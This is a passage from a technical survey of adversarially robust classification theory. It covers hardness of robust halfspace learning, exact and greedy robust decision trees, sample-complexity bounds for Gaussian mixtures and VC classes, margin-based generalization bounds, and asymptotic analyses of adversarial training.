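Finding the minimiser gets harder in higher dimensions, but the statistical rate does not get worse in the same way. Mohammadi and van de Geer prove the n^(−1/3) rate for boundaries in any fixed number of dimensions, provided a fixed number of parameters describes the boundary and the population error has a well-curved minimum.

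*The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) studies this computation. A halfspace is the set of inputs that a linear classifier labels positive. "Proper" means that the learner must output a halfspace, and "agnostic" means that even the best halfspace may make errors. The paper notes that earlier hardness results imply that it is intractable to get arbitrarily close to the lowest robust error of any halfspace, for ℓ₂, ℓ∞ and the norms between them.

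They therefore relax the task in two ways. The learner's halfspace only has to withstand perturbations within a slightly smaller budget, such as 90% of the original, and its error may be slightly larger than the optimum, say by a factor of 1.1. Their algorithm uses an existing learner that updates its halfspace whenever it makes a mistake. This learner makes at most M mistakes if some halfspace fits all its examples with a margin.

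The algorithm repeatedly picks a random training example that the current halfspace misclassifies and gives it to this learner. If the best halfspace also misclassifies that example, using it can make the run fail. A run succeeds if it avoids all such examples, which happens with probability 2^(−O(M)). The algorithm therefore does 2^(O(M)) runs and keeps the best result.

For inputs scaled to have norm at most 1 and an adversary with budget γ, the running times and sample sizes with these relaxations are:

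| Adversary | Running time | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ₂ | 2^(O(1/γ²)), times a polynomial in d and 1/α | O(1/(α²γ²)) |
| ℓ∞ | d^(O(1/γ²)), times a polynomial in 1/α | O(log d/(α²γ²)) |

Here α is the additional error the learner may make. Against an ℓ∞ adversary, the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of d, but the running time is a power of d whose exponent grows as the budget shrinks. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that proper learners cannot run substantially faster when the reduction in the budget is small enough. Their proof assumes the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that finding even approximate solutions to certain logic problems takes exponential time.

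These results concern the worst case over all data distributions. For the balanced Gaussian mixture, the best robust halfspace is a soft-thresholded mean, which is easy to estimate once the learner knows the form of the distribution. Even without that knowledge, polynomial-time algorithms exist when some halfspace makes no robust errors on the data. The problem is hard when every halfspace makes some robust errors and the learner has to work out which examples to misclassify.

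### Decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of tests of the form "is feature j above this threshold?" and assigns a label at each end point, or leaf. A tree with a single test, called a stump, is the threshold classifier from the start of this section applied to one of several features. Larger trees divide the input space into boxes with constant labels, so their boundaries consist of flat pieces, like the step function in the Manhattan model.

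Vos and Verwer (2021), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, observe that a perturbation matters only if it moves an example into a different leaf of the decision tree. The adversary therefore chooses from a finite set of reachable leaves, and an example counts as an error if any of them has the wrong label. This turns minimising the adversarial 0-1 loss into a single combinatorial problem without an inner maximisation. Vos and Verwer write the problem in two forms that standard software can solve. One is mixed-integer linear programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers, and the other is maximum satisfiability, in which the goal is to find an assignment that satisfies as many logical conditions as possible.

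Given enough time, the software finds the best possible tree of a chosen depth and proves that it is the best. In Vos and Verwer's experiments, it could prove this only up to depth 2 (two questions in a row) for most datasets, and up to depth 4 for some. They expect their method to be useful for datasets of up to a few thousand examples and tens of features.

Faster methods build the tree greedily, choosing one question at a time without reconsidering it. The 0-1 loss is a poor guide for these choices because it often does not change. Suppose a leaf contains 8 positive and 4 negative examples, and a question separates out 4 of the positives. The other side has 4 of each class, so the tree still makes 4 errors on these examples, although one side now contains only positives. Many greedy methods therefore use a surrogate called Gini impurity, which is lower when leaves are closer to having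 a single class. GROOT, an earlier method by Vos and Verwer, uses a version that accounts for the adversary.

Greedy methods can fail completely on the XOR pattern, where two opposite corners of a square are positive and the other two are negative. No single split helps, but a depth-2 tree with three splits separates the classes. At ε = 0.1, GROOT and another greedy method, TREANT, found no good split, while the exact method found the best tree.

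On real data the difference was much smaller. When the software could prove which tree was best, GROOT's accuracy on perturbed training points was at least 92% of that tree's, except in one case where it was about 87%. Vos and Verwer also compared eight methods on perturbed test points from eight datasets, giving each method 30 minutes per run. Average accuracy ranged from 69.2% to 73.5%, and the best result came from an exact solver that started from GROOT's tree. So for small trees, the worst-case difficulty of 0-1 training often has little effect on accuracy in practice.

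Guo, Teng and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting*, train trees directly on the adversarial 0-1 loss in O(n log n) time, about the time it takes to sort the data. According to *Cultivating Archipelago of Forests* (2024), the method builds the tree greedily, uses sorted lists to evaluate possible thresholds, and splits a leaf only when that helps. It is fast because it gives up the guarantee of finding the best tree.

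Combining many trees makes even the attack harder to compute. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, study boosting, which sums the outputs of many small trees. For T stumps and an ℓ∞ adversary, they compute the exact worst-case loss of an example in O(T log T) time, because each stump uses one feature and the adversary can treat the features separately. For larger trees, they compute and minimise an upper bound instead. They report robust error, but they train on a loss that is exponential in the signed score, not on the 0-1 loss.

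The tree experiments also show what happens when the budget is too large. Vos and Verwer bound the accuracy of any classifier on perturbed data by pairing indistinguishable examples from opposite classes, much as Bhagoji and colleagues do. With features scaled to run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.1 has no effect on this bound for a dataset about printing faults. With the same budget on a dataset of blood donors, no classifier can do better than always predicting the more common class, as with the single threshold when ε exceeds μ. Vos and Verwer therefore chose three budgets for each dataset so that the bound was intermediate between these two cases. They trained on a fixed 80% of each dataset, so their experiments do not show how clean or robust error changes with n.

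## Sample-size bounds proved directly for robust error

One can prove sample-size bounds for robust error without minimising the 0-1 loss, which is hard. In the Gaussian mixture, the robust error of every linear classifier has a closed form, so one can choose the weights by a simple rule, such as averaging, and use the formula to calculate how many examples are enough. To show that fewer are not enough, one usually proves that a small training set contains too little information for any learner to reach low robust error, whatever loss it minimises.

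Results on how many more examples robustness requires seem to conflict. For some distributions, learning a robust classifier takes many times more examples than learning an accurate one, by a factor that grows with the number of features d. In the worst case over all distributions, however, the factor is constant.

### One example for accuracy, about √d for robustness

Schmidt and colleagues scale the Gaussian mixture so that clean classification stays easy as d grows. The mean has length ‖μ‖₂ = √d, so a typical feature has a mean of size 1. The noise σ is at most c·d^(1/4) for a small constant c.

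One labelled example (x, y) is then enough for a clean error below 1%, with the weight vector w = yx. The weights are very noisy, but their noise is independent of the noise in a test point, so most of it cancels in the sum over features. The score on a test point of class +1 has mean ⟨w,μ⟩ ≈ d and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂ ≈ σ²√d. With σ = c·d^(1/4), the clean error is therefore about Φ(−1/c²) for any d.

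An ℓ∞ adversary with budget ε subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the score. The noise in the weights does not cancel in this norm and makes ‖w‖₁ about 0.8σd, so a budget of 1.25/σ is enough to reduce the average score from d to zero. Averaging yᵢxᵢ over n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n and the amount the adversary subtracts to about 0.8εσd/√n. That amount is less than d once n exceeds about 0.64ε²σ², which is of order ε²√d.

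Schmidt and colleagues prove a version of this with explicit probabilities. For perturbation budgets ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, a constant times ε²√d examples give the averaging classifier a robust error of at most 1%. For smaller budgets, one example is enough.

The next table applies the closed formulas to 10,000 features with mean 1 and σ = 5.

| n | Clean error | Robust error, ε = 0.25 | Robust error, ε = 0.5 |
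|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.01% | About 53% | Over 99% |
| 4 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.1% | About 71% |
| 16 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

The cost of robustness grows without limit as d increases, but in this example it comes to only a few extra examples.

### Why no learner can do much better

For the lower bound, Schmidt and colleagues draw the mean μ itself at random, from N(0, I), and let any learner see n examples. Let u be the average of yᵢxᵢ. Given the training data, the best estimate of μ is

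μ′ = n·u/(σ² + n),

and a new positive point is normally distributed around μ′, a new negative point around −μ′. Suppose no entry of μ′ is larger than ε in size. The adversary can then subtract μ′ from every positive point and add it to every negative one. Both classes now have the same distribution around zero, so a test point carries no information about its label, and every classifier has a robust error of at least 50%.

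The entries of μ′ are independent normal variables with variance n/(σ² + n), and the largest of d standard normal variables is about √(2 log d). The attack therefore usually works until n reaches about ε²σ²/(2 log d). With σ = c·d^(1/4), this threshold is of order ε²√d/log d, so the lower bound matches the upper bound up to a logarithmic factor. When n is below the threshold, any learner has expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2.

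The attack uses only the training data and works against every classifier trained on them. But the proof assumes that the learner knows nothing about μ in advance. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that for real images, prior knowledge, for example in a network's architecture, could make it possible to learn from fewer samples than the bound requires.

The exponent of d is ½, and later papers by other groups report the same exponent. The same paper also gives a bound that is linear in d for a different model, but that bound also works out to about √d examples.

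### A thresholding step that removes the cost

That second model is a Bernoulli model like the one Chen and colleagues use. Each feature is +1 or −1 and takes the usual value for its class with probability ½ + τ. Schmidt and colleagues set τ to a constant times d^(−1/4), so that one example is again enough to reach a clean error of 1%.

They prove that a learner restricted to linear classifiers needs at least on the order of ε²d/log d examples to do much better than chance on perturbed points. But no linear classifier can have a small robust error if ε exceeds 3τ, because the mean of each feature has magnitude only 2τ. So when a linear classifier can have a small robust error, ε² is at most of order 1/√d, and ε²d at most of order √d.

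A nonlinear classifier does not need the extra samples. It first replaces every feature by +1 or −1 according to its sign. An adversary with a budget ε below 1 cannot change the sign of a feature that is +1 or −1, so this step undoes any such attack. The classifier learned from a single example then has a robust error of at most 1% for every ε below 1. The lower bound for the Gaussian model covers nonlinear classifiers too, so they cannot avoid the need for extra samples there.

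Schmidt and colleagues tested the same idea on MNIST in 2018, because its pixels are mostly close to black or white. A network with fixed thresholding filters as its first layer needed far fewer images to reach a given robust accuracy. Even without adversarial training, it came close to the best robustness of the time at ε = 0.1. On CIFAR10, whose pixels take many values, the filters made no significant difference.

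They also trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR10 and SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. For each subset size, they kept the best accuracy across several amounts of training and network sizes. Reaching a given accuracy took many more training images on perturbed test points than on clean ones, and on SVHN clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. These networks minimised a surrogate loss by gradient descent, so their results reflect both the need for data and any weakness of the training method, whereas the Gaussian lower bound applies to any training method.

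### The adversarial signal-to-noise ratio

The results so far concern when the robust error falls below a fixed level. In *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) instead study how fast it approaches the lowest achievable value. They allow any covariance matrix Σ for the noise and any norm for the adversary.

Their measure of difficulty is the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio,

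r = 2 · min over ‖z‖ ≤ ε of √( (μ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − z) ).

The ratio r is the distance between the two class centres, in units of the noise, after the adversary has moved them as close together as it can. The lowest possible robust error is Φ(−r/2). For an ℓ∞ adversary and independent noise with σ = 1, r is twice the length of the soft-thresholded mean η(μ).

The ordinary signal-to-noise ratio, with ε = 0, can be a poor predictor of robust error. Dan and colleagues compare two mixtures with σ = 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 6/√d. In the first, every feature has mean 6/√d, and in the second, one feature has mean 6 and the rest have mean 0. The centres are 12 apart in both, so the best clean error is the same, about one in a billion. The adversary can merge the centres of the first mixture, which gives r = 0 and a robust error of 50%. For the second mixture with large d, r stays close to 12, and the best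 robust error is almost as low as the best clean error.

Their learner estimates the mean and covariance from the training data, solves the minimisation above for those estimates, and uses Σ̂⁻¹(μ̂ − ẑ) as its weights. For large n, its excess robust risk is at most of order

e^(−r²/8) · r · d/n.

They also prove a minimax lower bound. For any learner, there is a mixture with the same r on which the learner's excess risk is at least of order e^(−r²/8)·d/n, up to a correction in the exponent that matters less as r grows.

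The rate is d/n, not √(d/n), because small errors in the weights barely matter near the optimum. Suppose the noise is known to be independent with σ = 1, and let t be the average robust score divided by its standard deviation, so that the robust error is Φ(−t). The best possible t is r/2. The decomposition in their proof then shows that the learner's t falls short of this by at most

‖u − μ‖₂² / (2‖η(u)‖₂).

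The squared error ‖u − μ‖₂² averages d/n, and ‖η(u)‖₂ tends to r/2, so the shortfall is at most about d/(nr). Multiplying the shortfall by the normal density at r/2 gives the excess risk, and the density contributes the factor e^(−r²/8).

In this case the learner's weights are the soft-thresholded training average. Adversarial training with the linear loss produces the same classifier when the weights are constrained to a ball. A surrogate loss can therefore achieve the best rate for robust error, at least when the noise has this simple form.

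Plain averaging, the rule Schmidt and colleagues analyse, converges to the best classifier for clean points, so it can miss the lowest possible robust error. Dan and colleagues simulate a case with 50 features and a perturbation budget of ε = 0.1. One feature has mean 1.1 and the others have mean 0.1, equal to the budget. The best robust classifier ignores the weak features and has a robust error of 15.9%. Averaging levels off at 19.9%, however much data it uses.

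The rates √d and d/n are compatible because √d describes how many samples the learner needs to reach 1% robust error, while d/n describes how quickly its robust error approaches the optimum. In the scaling of Schmidt and colleagues, r grows like d^(1/4), so the best robust error is far below 1% and the learner reaches 1% long before it is close to the optimum.

### Is the extra cost just a harder problem?

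Dan and colleagues derive their lower bound from the clean problem. Any classifier's robust error is at least its clean error on a mixture whose centres the adversary has shifted by ε or less. When the shift brings the centres as close together as possible, the best robust classifier for the original mixture is also the best clean classifier for the shifted one, and the two errors are equal. Learning a robust classifier is therefore at least as hard as learning a clean classifier for the shifted, noisier mixture.

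When σ = 1 and the ℓ₂ adversary's budget ε is less than ‖μ‖₂, the factor e^(−r²/8) is exp(ε‖μ‖₂ − ε²/2) times its clean counterpart. With ‖μ‖₂ = 3 and ε = 1, that ratio is about 12. The lowest achievable error rises by a factor of 17 (from 0.13% to 2.3%), so relative to that error the learner is no worse off than in the clean case.

Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, make this objection to the Gaussian results. To remove the effect, they study data for which some linear classifier makes no robust errors, so the best clean error and the best robust error are both zero. They also fix the ratio ρ of the data's Euclidean diameter to its margin, the Euclidean distance from the best linear boundary to the nearest point.

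The linear classifier with the largest margin has an expected clean error of at most order ρ²/n, a classical bound that does not depend on d. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that every learner has an expected robust error of at least order d/n on some distribution in the family. This lower bound holds for every ℓ_p adversary with p > 1, including ℓ∞, and for any fixed ρ above 20.

In the hard distributions, the adversary's budget takes up the entire gap between the classes, so only one linear boundary is robust. The learner can locate that boundary only from examples near the edges of the two classes, and the number of such examples it needs grows with d. Clean accuracy does not require these examples, because any boundary in the gap classifies the unperturbed data correctly.

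Extra separation removes the cost. Suppose the two classes are still a positive distance apart after expanding every point to include all its allowed perturbations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues adapt the perceptron, an algorithm that goes through the examples one at a time:

1. Move the example within the budget to where the current weights w give it the lowest signed score.
2. If the perturbed point z has the wrong label, add yz to w.
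3. Otherwise leave w unchanged.

The expected robust error is at most of order (Δ/γ)²/n, where Δ is the Euclidean diameter of the expanded data and γ is the margin that remains after expansion. The bound depends on the dimension d only through Δ and γ. Under an ℓ∞ adversary, Δ is at least 2ε√d, so the bound is independent of d only if γ also grows like √d, as it does when every feature separates the classes by a similar amount.

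### Bounds for every distribution

Distribution-free theory assumes nothing about the data and limits the set of classifiers instead. The standard measure of such a set's complexity is its VC dimension v, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with an intercept, v = d + 1.

Without an adversary, a learner needs on the order of v/α examples to reach a clean error of α if some classifier in the set makes no errors. Otherwise, it needs on the order of v/α² examples to get within α of the lowest clean error in the set. A learner can achieve this with close to the fewest examples possible by minimising the 0-1 loss on the training set.

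The adversarial VC dimension counts patterns of robust errors instead of patterns of labels. If this dimension is finite, minimising the adversarial 0-1 loss works with a number of examples proportional to the dimension. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it is still d + 1 for linear classifiers, so the worst-case guarantees for clean and robust learning are similar. For other sets of classifiers, it can be larger or smaller than v.

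*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) constructs a set of classifiers with VC dimension 1 on which adversarial training fails.

The construction starts with 3m points, far enough apart that their perturbations never overlap. For every choice of m of these points, the class of classifiers contains one that outputs negative at a single location near each chosen point and positive everywhere else. No two classifiers share a negative location, which keeps the VC dimension at 1. If the data is uniform over 2m of the points, all labeled positive, then the classifier with its negative locations near the other m points makes no robust errors.

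A learner with m examples has seen at most m of the 2m points. It can choose a classifier with no faults on the points it has seen, but every classifier has faults on some of the others, and the learner cannot tell which of those belong to the data. On average, at least half the faults fall on points that do, which gives a robust error of at least 25%. Combining such constructions for every m gives a single set of classifiers that no learner can robustly learn from any amount of data if it must output a member of the set.

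An improper learner, which does not have that restriction, can easily succeed by taking a majority vote of any three classifiers. No two classifiers have a fault at the same location, so the vote labels every location positive.

Montasser and colleagues prove that an improper learner can robustly learn every set of classifiers with finite VC dimension v, against every adversary. Their learner uses boosting to combine many adversarially trained classifiers, training them in sequence and concentrating on points that the earlier ones got wrong. If some classifier in the set makes no robust errors, the learner needs about v·v*/α examples, up to logarithmic factors. The dual VC dimension v* is the VC dimension when points and classifiers swap roles. For linear classifiers v* is of the same order as v, but in general it can be as large as 2^(v+1) − 1, so the bound can be exponential in v.

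A finite VC dimension is sufficient but not necessary for robust learning. If the adversary can turn any input into any other, only the two constant classifiers matter, and one example can be enough to choose between them even when the set contains every possible classifier. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) makes the same point and notes that the known sample bounds were still exponential in the VC dimension v.

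### Voting removes the exponential

Two papers in 2026 independently removed the exponential dependence on the VC dimension v. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) draws many random samples from the training set, minimises the adversarial 0-1 loss on each, and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. When some classifier in the class makes no robust errors, the robust error of the vote is of order v/n.

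Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, obtain the same rate by keeping each training example with probability ½. They also treat the case where every classifier makes some robust errors, by learning how large a majority the vote should require. Up to constants, their sample sizes are

(v + log(1/δ))/α if some classifier makes no robust errors, and (v + log(1/δ))/α² in general,

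where δ is the probability that the learner fails. These are the same as the best possible bounds without an adversary.

The short proof for the first case uses the vote over all subsets of n training examples and leaves out one example at a time.

1. Suppose that for q of the examples, the vote without that example fails at some perturbation of it. Fix one such perturbed point for each. At least half of the subsets that omit the example produce a classifier that is wrong there, which is at least a quarter of all subsets.
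2. The average classifier is therefore wrong at q/4 or more of these q points. This is possible only if at least one subset in 16 produces a classifier that is wrong at q/5 or more of them.
3. A classifier makes no robust errors on the examples in its own subset, so all its mistakes are on omitted examples. Any particular pattern of q/5 or more mistakes can come from at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of the subsets.
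4. For q ≥ v, classifiers from a set with VC dimension v can produce at most (eq/v)^v patterns on q points, where e is about 2.718. So 1/16 is at most (eq/v)^v · 2^(−q/5), which is false once q exceeds 60v.

The vote therefore fails on at most 60v of the n left-out examples, and its expected robust error after training on n − 1 examples is at most 60v/n. This bound does not depend on the number of classifiers in the set or on the size or shape of the perturbations.

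The remaining difficulty is computational. Montasser shows that about v* rounds of adversarial training are enough when some classifier makes no robust errors. He also constructs sets where v* − 1 rounds are too few for any learner that relies on such rounds, even with unlimited data. Without an adversary, a vote over the classifiers from three rounds of ordinary training achieves the best rate. Each round of adversarial training must also minimise the adversarial 0-1 loss exactly, which is intractable in many cases. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting over networks trained by ordinary adversarial training would improve robustness.

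These results do not conflict with the extra cost for Gaussians or for separated data, as the orders of magnitude show.

| Data | Examples for clean error α | Examples for robust error α |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture, scaled as by Schmidt and colleagues, α = 1% | 1 | ε²√d, up to a logarithm |
| Linear classifiers, no slack for the adversary, fixed ρ | 1/α | At least d/α |
| Worst case, VC dimension v, some classifier with no errors | v/α | v/α |

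The worst distributions already require v/α examples without an adversary, and an adversary raises this worst-case number by at most a constant factor. An adversary can still make an easy distribution harder. The Gaussian mixture and the separated data are easy to classify on clean points because their margins are large, and the adversary removes that advantage.

### Why clean error can rise while excess robust risk falls

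A minimax bound describes the best learner on the distribution that is worst for it, while the learning curves of Min and colleagues describe adversarial training on one distribution, so neither determines the other. In the construction with VC dimension 1, adversarial training keeps a large robust error while a vote reaches zero robust error. Because the worst distribution can change with n, a lower bound of d/n need not be the learning curve of any single distribution.

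The bounds also concern robust error, whereas Min and colleagues measure the loss on clean points. The two move in opposite directions in the Manhattan model, and they can do so even for a learner with the best possible rate. Suppose one feature has mean 1.24, another hundred have mean 0.2, all have σ = 1, and ε = 0.24. The learner uses the soft-thresholded training average. Its approximate error rates are:

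| n | Clean error | Robust error | Excess robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16% | 70% | 54 points |
| 50 | 6% | 25% | 10 points |
| 400 | 9% | 17% | 1 point |
| Unlimited | 10.7% | 15.9% | 0 |

Robust error falls throughout, but clean error nearly doubles after n = 50 because, as with the linear loss, more data leads the learner to drop the hundred weak features. Excess risk is measured relative to the best robust classifier, which has a clean error of 10.7%, and the learner chooses classifiers with lower clean error at some smaller sample sizes.

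A bound on robust error also bounds clean error, because clean error never exceeds robust error. In this example, clean error cannot end up above 15.9%. The bound is useless when the budget is at least as large as every mean, since the lowest robust error is then 50%. Dan and colleagues exclude this case by requiring r to stay above a positive constant.

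## Classifiers trained on margin losses and judged by accuracy

Practitioners usually train on a margin loss, such as the hinge or logistic loss, and then report the error rate. Two kinds of theorem apply to this practice. Margin bounds give an upper bound on robust error for any data distribution, though it is often too high to be useful. Exact asymptotic formulas give the error rates themselves, but only for linear classifiers on Gaussian data.

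In the curves from these formulas, clean and robust error both fall as the training set grows. With a small training set, though, adversarial training produces a higher robust error against some attacks than ordinary training does.

### From ramp loss to robust error

The ramp loss, which falls from 1 at a score of zero to 0 at a score of ρ, is never below the 0-1 loss, so its average on perturbed test points is an upper bound on robust error. The learner can measure this average only on the training points, and because it chose the classifier to fit those points, the average may be larger on test points. A guarantee on robust error must therefore bound this difference.

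Rademacher complexity supplies that bound. Give each training example a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and find the function in the family F whose values agree best with those signs:

R(F) = (1/n) · E[ max over f in F of Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ].

A family that can fit random signs well can also fit chance patterns in the training set, so its training loss is a poor estimate of its test loss. Unlike the VC dimension, R(F) depends on the size of the weights and inputs.

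For robust error, the relevant family F̃ contains the worst-case signed scores, which are y⟨w,x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁ for a linear classifier and an ℓ∞ adversary. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the family satisfies

robust error ≤ (average ramp loss on perturbed training points) + (2/ρ)·R(F̃) + 3√( log(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The factor 1/ρ is the slope of the ramp. A wider ramp makes the complexity term smaller but assigns a partial loss to more correct answers.

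The guarantee bounds robust error only from above, so a high ramp loss is not evidence that a classifier is fragile. If a classifier's worst-case signed score is 0.01 at every point, its robust error is zero, but its ramp loss with ρ = 1 is 0.99. Setting ρ = 0.01 reduces the ramp loss to zero but makes the complexity term 100 times larger. The bound also cannot show whether more data helps or hurts a particular learner, because the learner's error can rise or fall with n while staying below a decreasing bound.

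### What the adversary adds for linear classifiers

The adversary subtracts the same amount, ε‖w‖₁, from every example's score. The complexity of the worst-case scores is therefore

R(F̃) = (1/n) · E[ max over w of Σᵢ σᵢ yᵢ⟨w,xᵢ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁ Σᵢ σᵢ ].

The last term can raise the maximum only when the random signs add up to a negative number. It then adds at most ε times the largest ‖w‖₁ in the family times |Σᵢ σᵢ|. The negative part of Σᵢ σᵢ averages at most √n/2, so the adversary raises the complexity by at most

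ε · (largest ‖w‖₁ in the family) / (2√n).

Among all w with ‖w‖₂ ≤ W, the largest ‖w‖₁ is W√d, reached when all weights are equal in size. If the constraint is ‖w‖₁ ≤ W instead, the maximum is W, so this term does not depend on the dimension. Yin and colleagues prove both statements and a lower bound showing that the √d is unavoidable under the constraint ‖w‖₂ ≤ W.

Their proof contains the same slip as the lemma of Chen and colleagues. It replaces ‖w‖₁ with ⟨w, sign(u)⟩, where u = Σᵢ σᵢyᵢxᵢ, and then maximises over weights of either sign. The slip is harmless here because the correct maximum, which sets some weights to zero, preserves the theorem's form and halves the upper bound on the extra term. Awasthi and colleagues publish this smaller constant, along with a lower bound on the same term that is smaller by a factor of √2.

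They also extend the result to any ℓ_r adversary. The extra term then involves the dual norm of the weights, and its largest value depends on how the learner constrains them:

| Adversary | Constraint on the weights | Largest dual norm |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ‖w‖₁ ≤ W | W |
| ℓ∞ | ‖w‖₂ ≤ W | W√d |
| ℓ∞ | ‖w‖∞ ≤ W (the box) | Wd |
| ℓ₂ | ‖w‖₁ ≤ W or ‖w‖₂ ≤ W | W |
| ℓ₂ | ‖w‖∞ ≤ W (the box) | W√d |

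Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, independently derived almost the same upper bound as Yin and colleagues. They treat the largest dual norm as a constant and conclude that the adversary has a fairly limited effect on generalization, whereas Yin and colleagues write that norm as W√d and conclude that robust generalization is hard.

For the Euclidean constraint, the ratio of the adversary's term to the clean bound depends on the budget relative to the size of the features. The clean complexity is at most W/√n times the root-mean-square length of the inputs. If each feature keeps a fixed size, this length grows as √d, as does the adversary's term. If a typical feature has a root-mean-square value of a, the adversary's term is therefore ε/(2a) of the clean bound in any dimension. For pixels with a = 1/3 and a budget of 0.1, that is 15%.

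Yin and colleagues instead kept the Euclidean length of each image fixed by rescaling its pixels. They trained linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST digits at 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels. At a given ε, the gap between training and test error grew with the number of pixels. But in the largest images, each pixel of the 784-pixel original becomes four copies, each half as bright. For a classifier that treats the four copies alike, the same ε is then as strong as 2ε on the original image. The experiment confirms the formula, but it does not show that higher resolution alone makes robustness harder.

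The drawback of constraining ‖w‖₁ is that it also limits the scores. Suppose all d features have mean μ > ε. The best average worst-case score is √d(μ − ε) under ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, but only μ − ε under ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1. The width ρ has to shrink by the same factor of √d, which cancels the gain from the ℓ₁ constraint. If only one feature is informative, the best average score is the same under both constraints, and the ℓ₁ constraint keeps its full advantage of √d. Yin and colleagues also found that an ℓ₁ penalty reduced the gap between training and test error on perturbed digits, both for linear classifiers and for a four-layer network. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a lower test error, since a penalty can raise the training error.

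Khim and Loh give a second version of the bound that separates the clean loss from the effect of the attack. Up to the complexity terms, robust error is at most

(average clean hinge loss) + ε‖w‖₁ · (share of training points with a worst-case score below 1).

The second term is zero if the classifier gets every perturbed training point right by a margin of 1, so it does not penalize large weights in a classifier that is already robust on its training set.

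### How loose the bounds are

The previous section's example had 10,000 features, each with mean 1 and noise σ = 5, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. Averaging 16 examples gave a robust error below 0.01%. With ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, the best classifier's worst-case scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, so a ramp of width 30 gives almost no training loss. The inputs have a length of about 510 and the adversary's term contributes 25, so the margin bound at 95% confidence is about 40/√n. This bound stays above 50%, the error of random guessing, until n reaches about 6,300.

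Without an adversary, the scores average 100, a ramp of width 80 fits, and about 1,100 examples bring the bound to 50%. With the adversary, the number of examples rises to 6,300, mostly because the ramp is narrower. The adversary's extra term, which contains the explicit dependence on dimension, accounts for little of the increase.

For neural networks, even the worst-case loss at a single point is hard to compute. Yin and colleagues replace it with a computable upper bound for networks with one hidden layer. Khim and Loh treat the network as a tree of paths from input to output and let the adversary choose a different perturbation for each path, which overstates its power. Both methods give valid upper bounds on robust error. However, *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that they do not bound the gap between robust training accuracy and robust test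 accuracy, because they control the complexity of a different loss. Awasthi and colleagues bound the adversarial loss itself for networks with one hidden layer.

### Exact error rates when n and d grow together

For Gaussian classes with equal noise, a linear classifier's error rates depend on three numbers: the average score ⟨w,μ⟩, the length ‖w‖₂, and the dual norm of w, which multiplies ε. With the linear loss, a formula for the trained weights gives all three. The hinge and logistic losses have no such formula, but if n and d both go to infinity with the ratio n/d fixed, the three numbers converge to values that do not depend on the particular training set.

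Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, and Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, compute these values in much the same way:

1. Replace the inner maximum with the penalty ε times the dual norm, so that training becomes an ordinary convex minimisation.
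2. Rewrite this as a minimisation over w and a maximisation over one new variable per example. The random data now enter through a single n × d matrix of Gaussian noise.
3. Replace the matrix with two independent Gaussian vectors, one of length n and one of length d. The convex Gaussian min-max theorem guarantees that the simpler problem has the same limits.
4. Reduce the simpler problem to a handful of scalar unknowns, solve for them numerically, and insert the results into the error formulas.

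Both papers keep ‖μ‖₂ fixed as d grows, so a typical feature has a mean of order 1/√d, and they shrink the ℓ∞ budget at the same rate. Simulations with 200 features (Taheri and colleagues) and 400 features (Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi) already match the limits closely.

The curves have two regimes. In the separable regime, some linear classifier correctly classifies every perturbed training point. The training loss then has no minimiser, because scaling up the weights keeps lowering it. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi show that gradient descent converges in direction to the classifier with the largest worst-case margin, so the algorithm determines which separating classifier is chosen. With more data, no linear classifier fits all the perturbed points, and the loss has a minimiser.

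They calculate the ratio δ* of examples to features at which the change happens. For an ℓ₂ adversary and σ = 1,

1/δ* = min over θ of E[ max(0, ε√(1+θ²) − θ‖μ‖₂ + √(1+θ²)·g)² ],

where g is a standard normal variable. The expression in the brackets is the amount by which the worst-case score falls short of zero, for weights with component θ along the mean and length 1 in the other directions. With ‖μ‖₂ = 1, the formula gives δ* of about 3.7 without an adversary and about 1.5 for ε = 0.5. A training set with two examples per feature is thus separable on clean points but not on perturbed ones.

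Adversarial training has different effects on clean accuracy in the two regimes, as the curves of Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi show:

| Adversary | Separable | Not separable |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ₂ | No effect | Raises clean accuracy |
| ℓ∞ | Lowers clean accuracy | Raises it for smaller budgets, then lowers it |

The "no effect" entry holds because an ℓ₂ adversary subtracts exactly ε from every score when the weight vector has length 1. This doesn't change which direction has the largest margin, so adversarial and ordinary training choose the same classifier.

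### Accuracy as the training set grows

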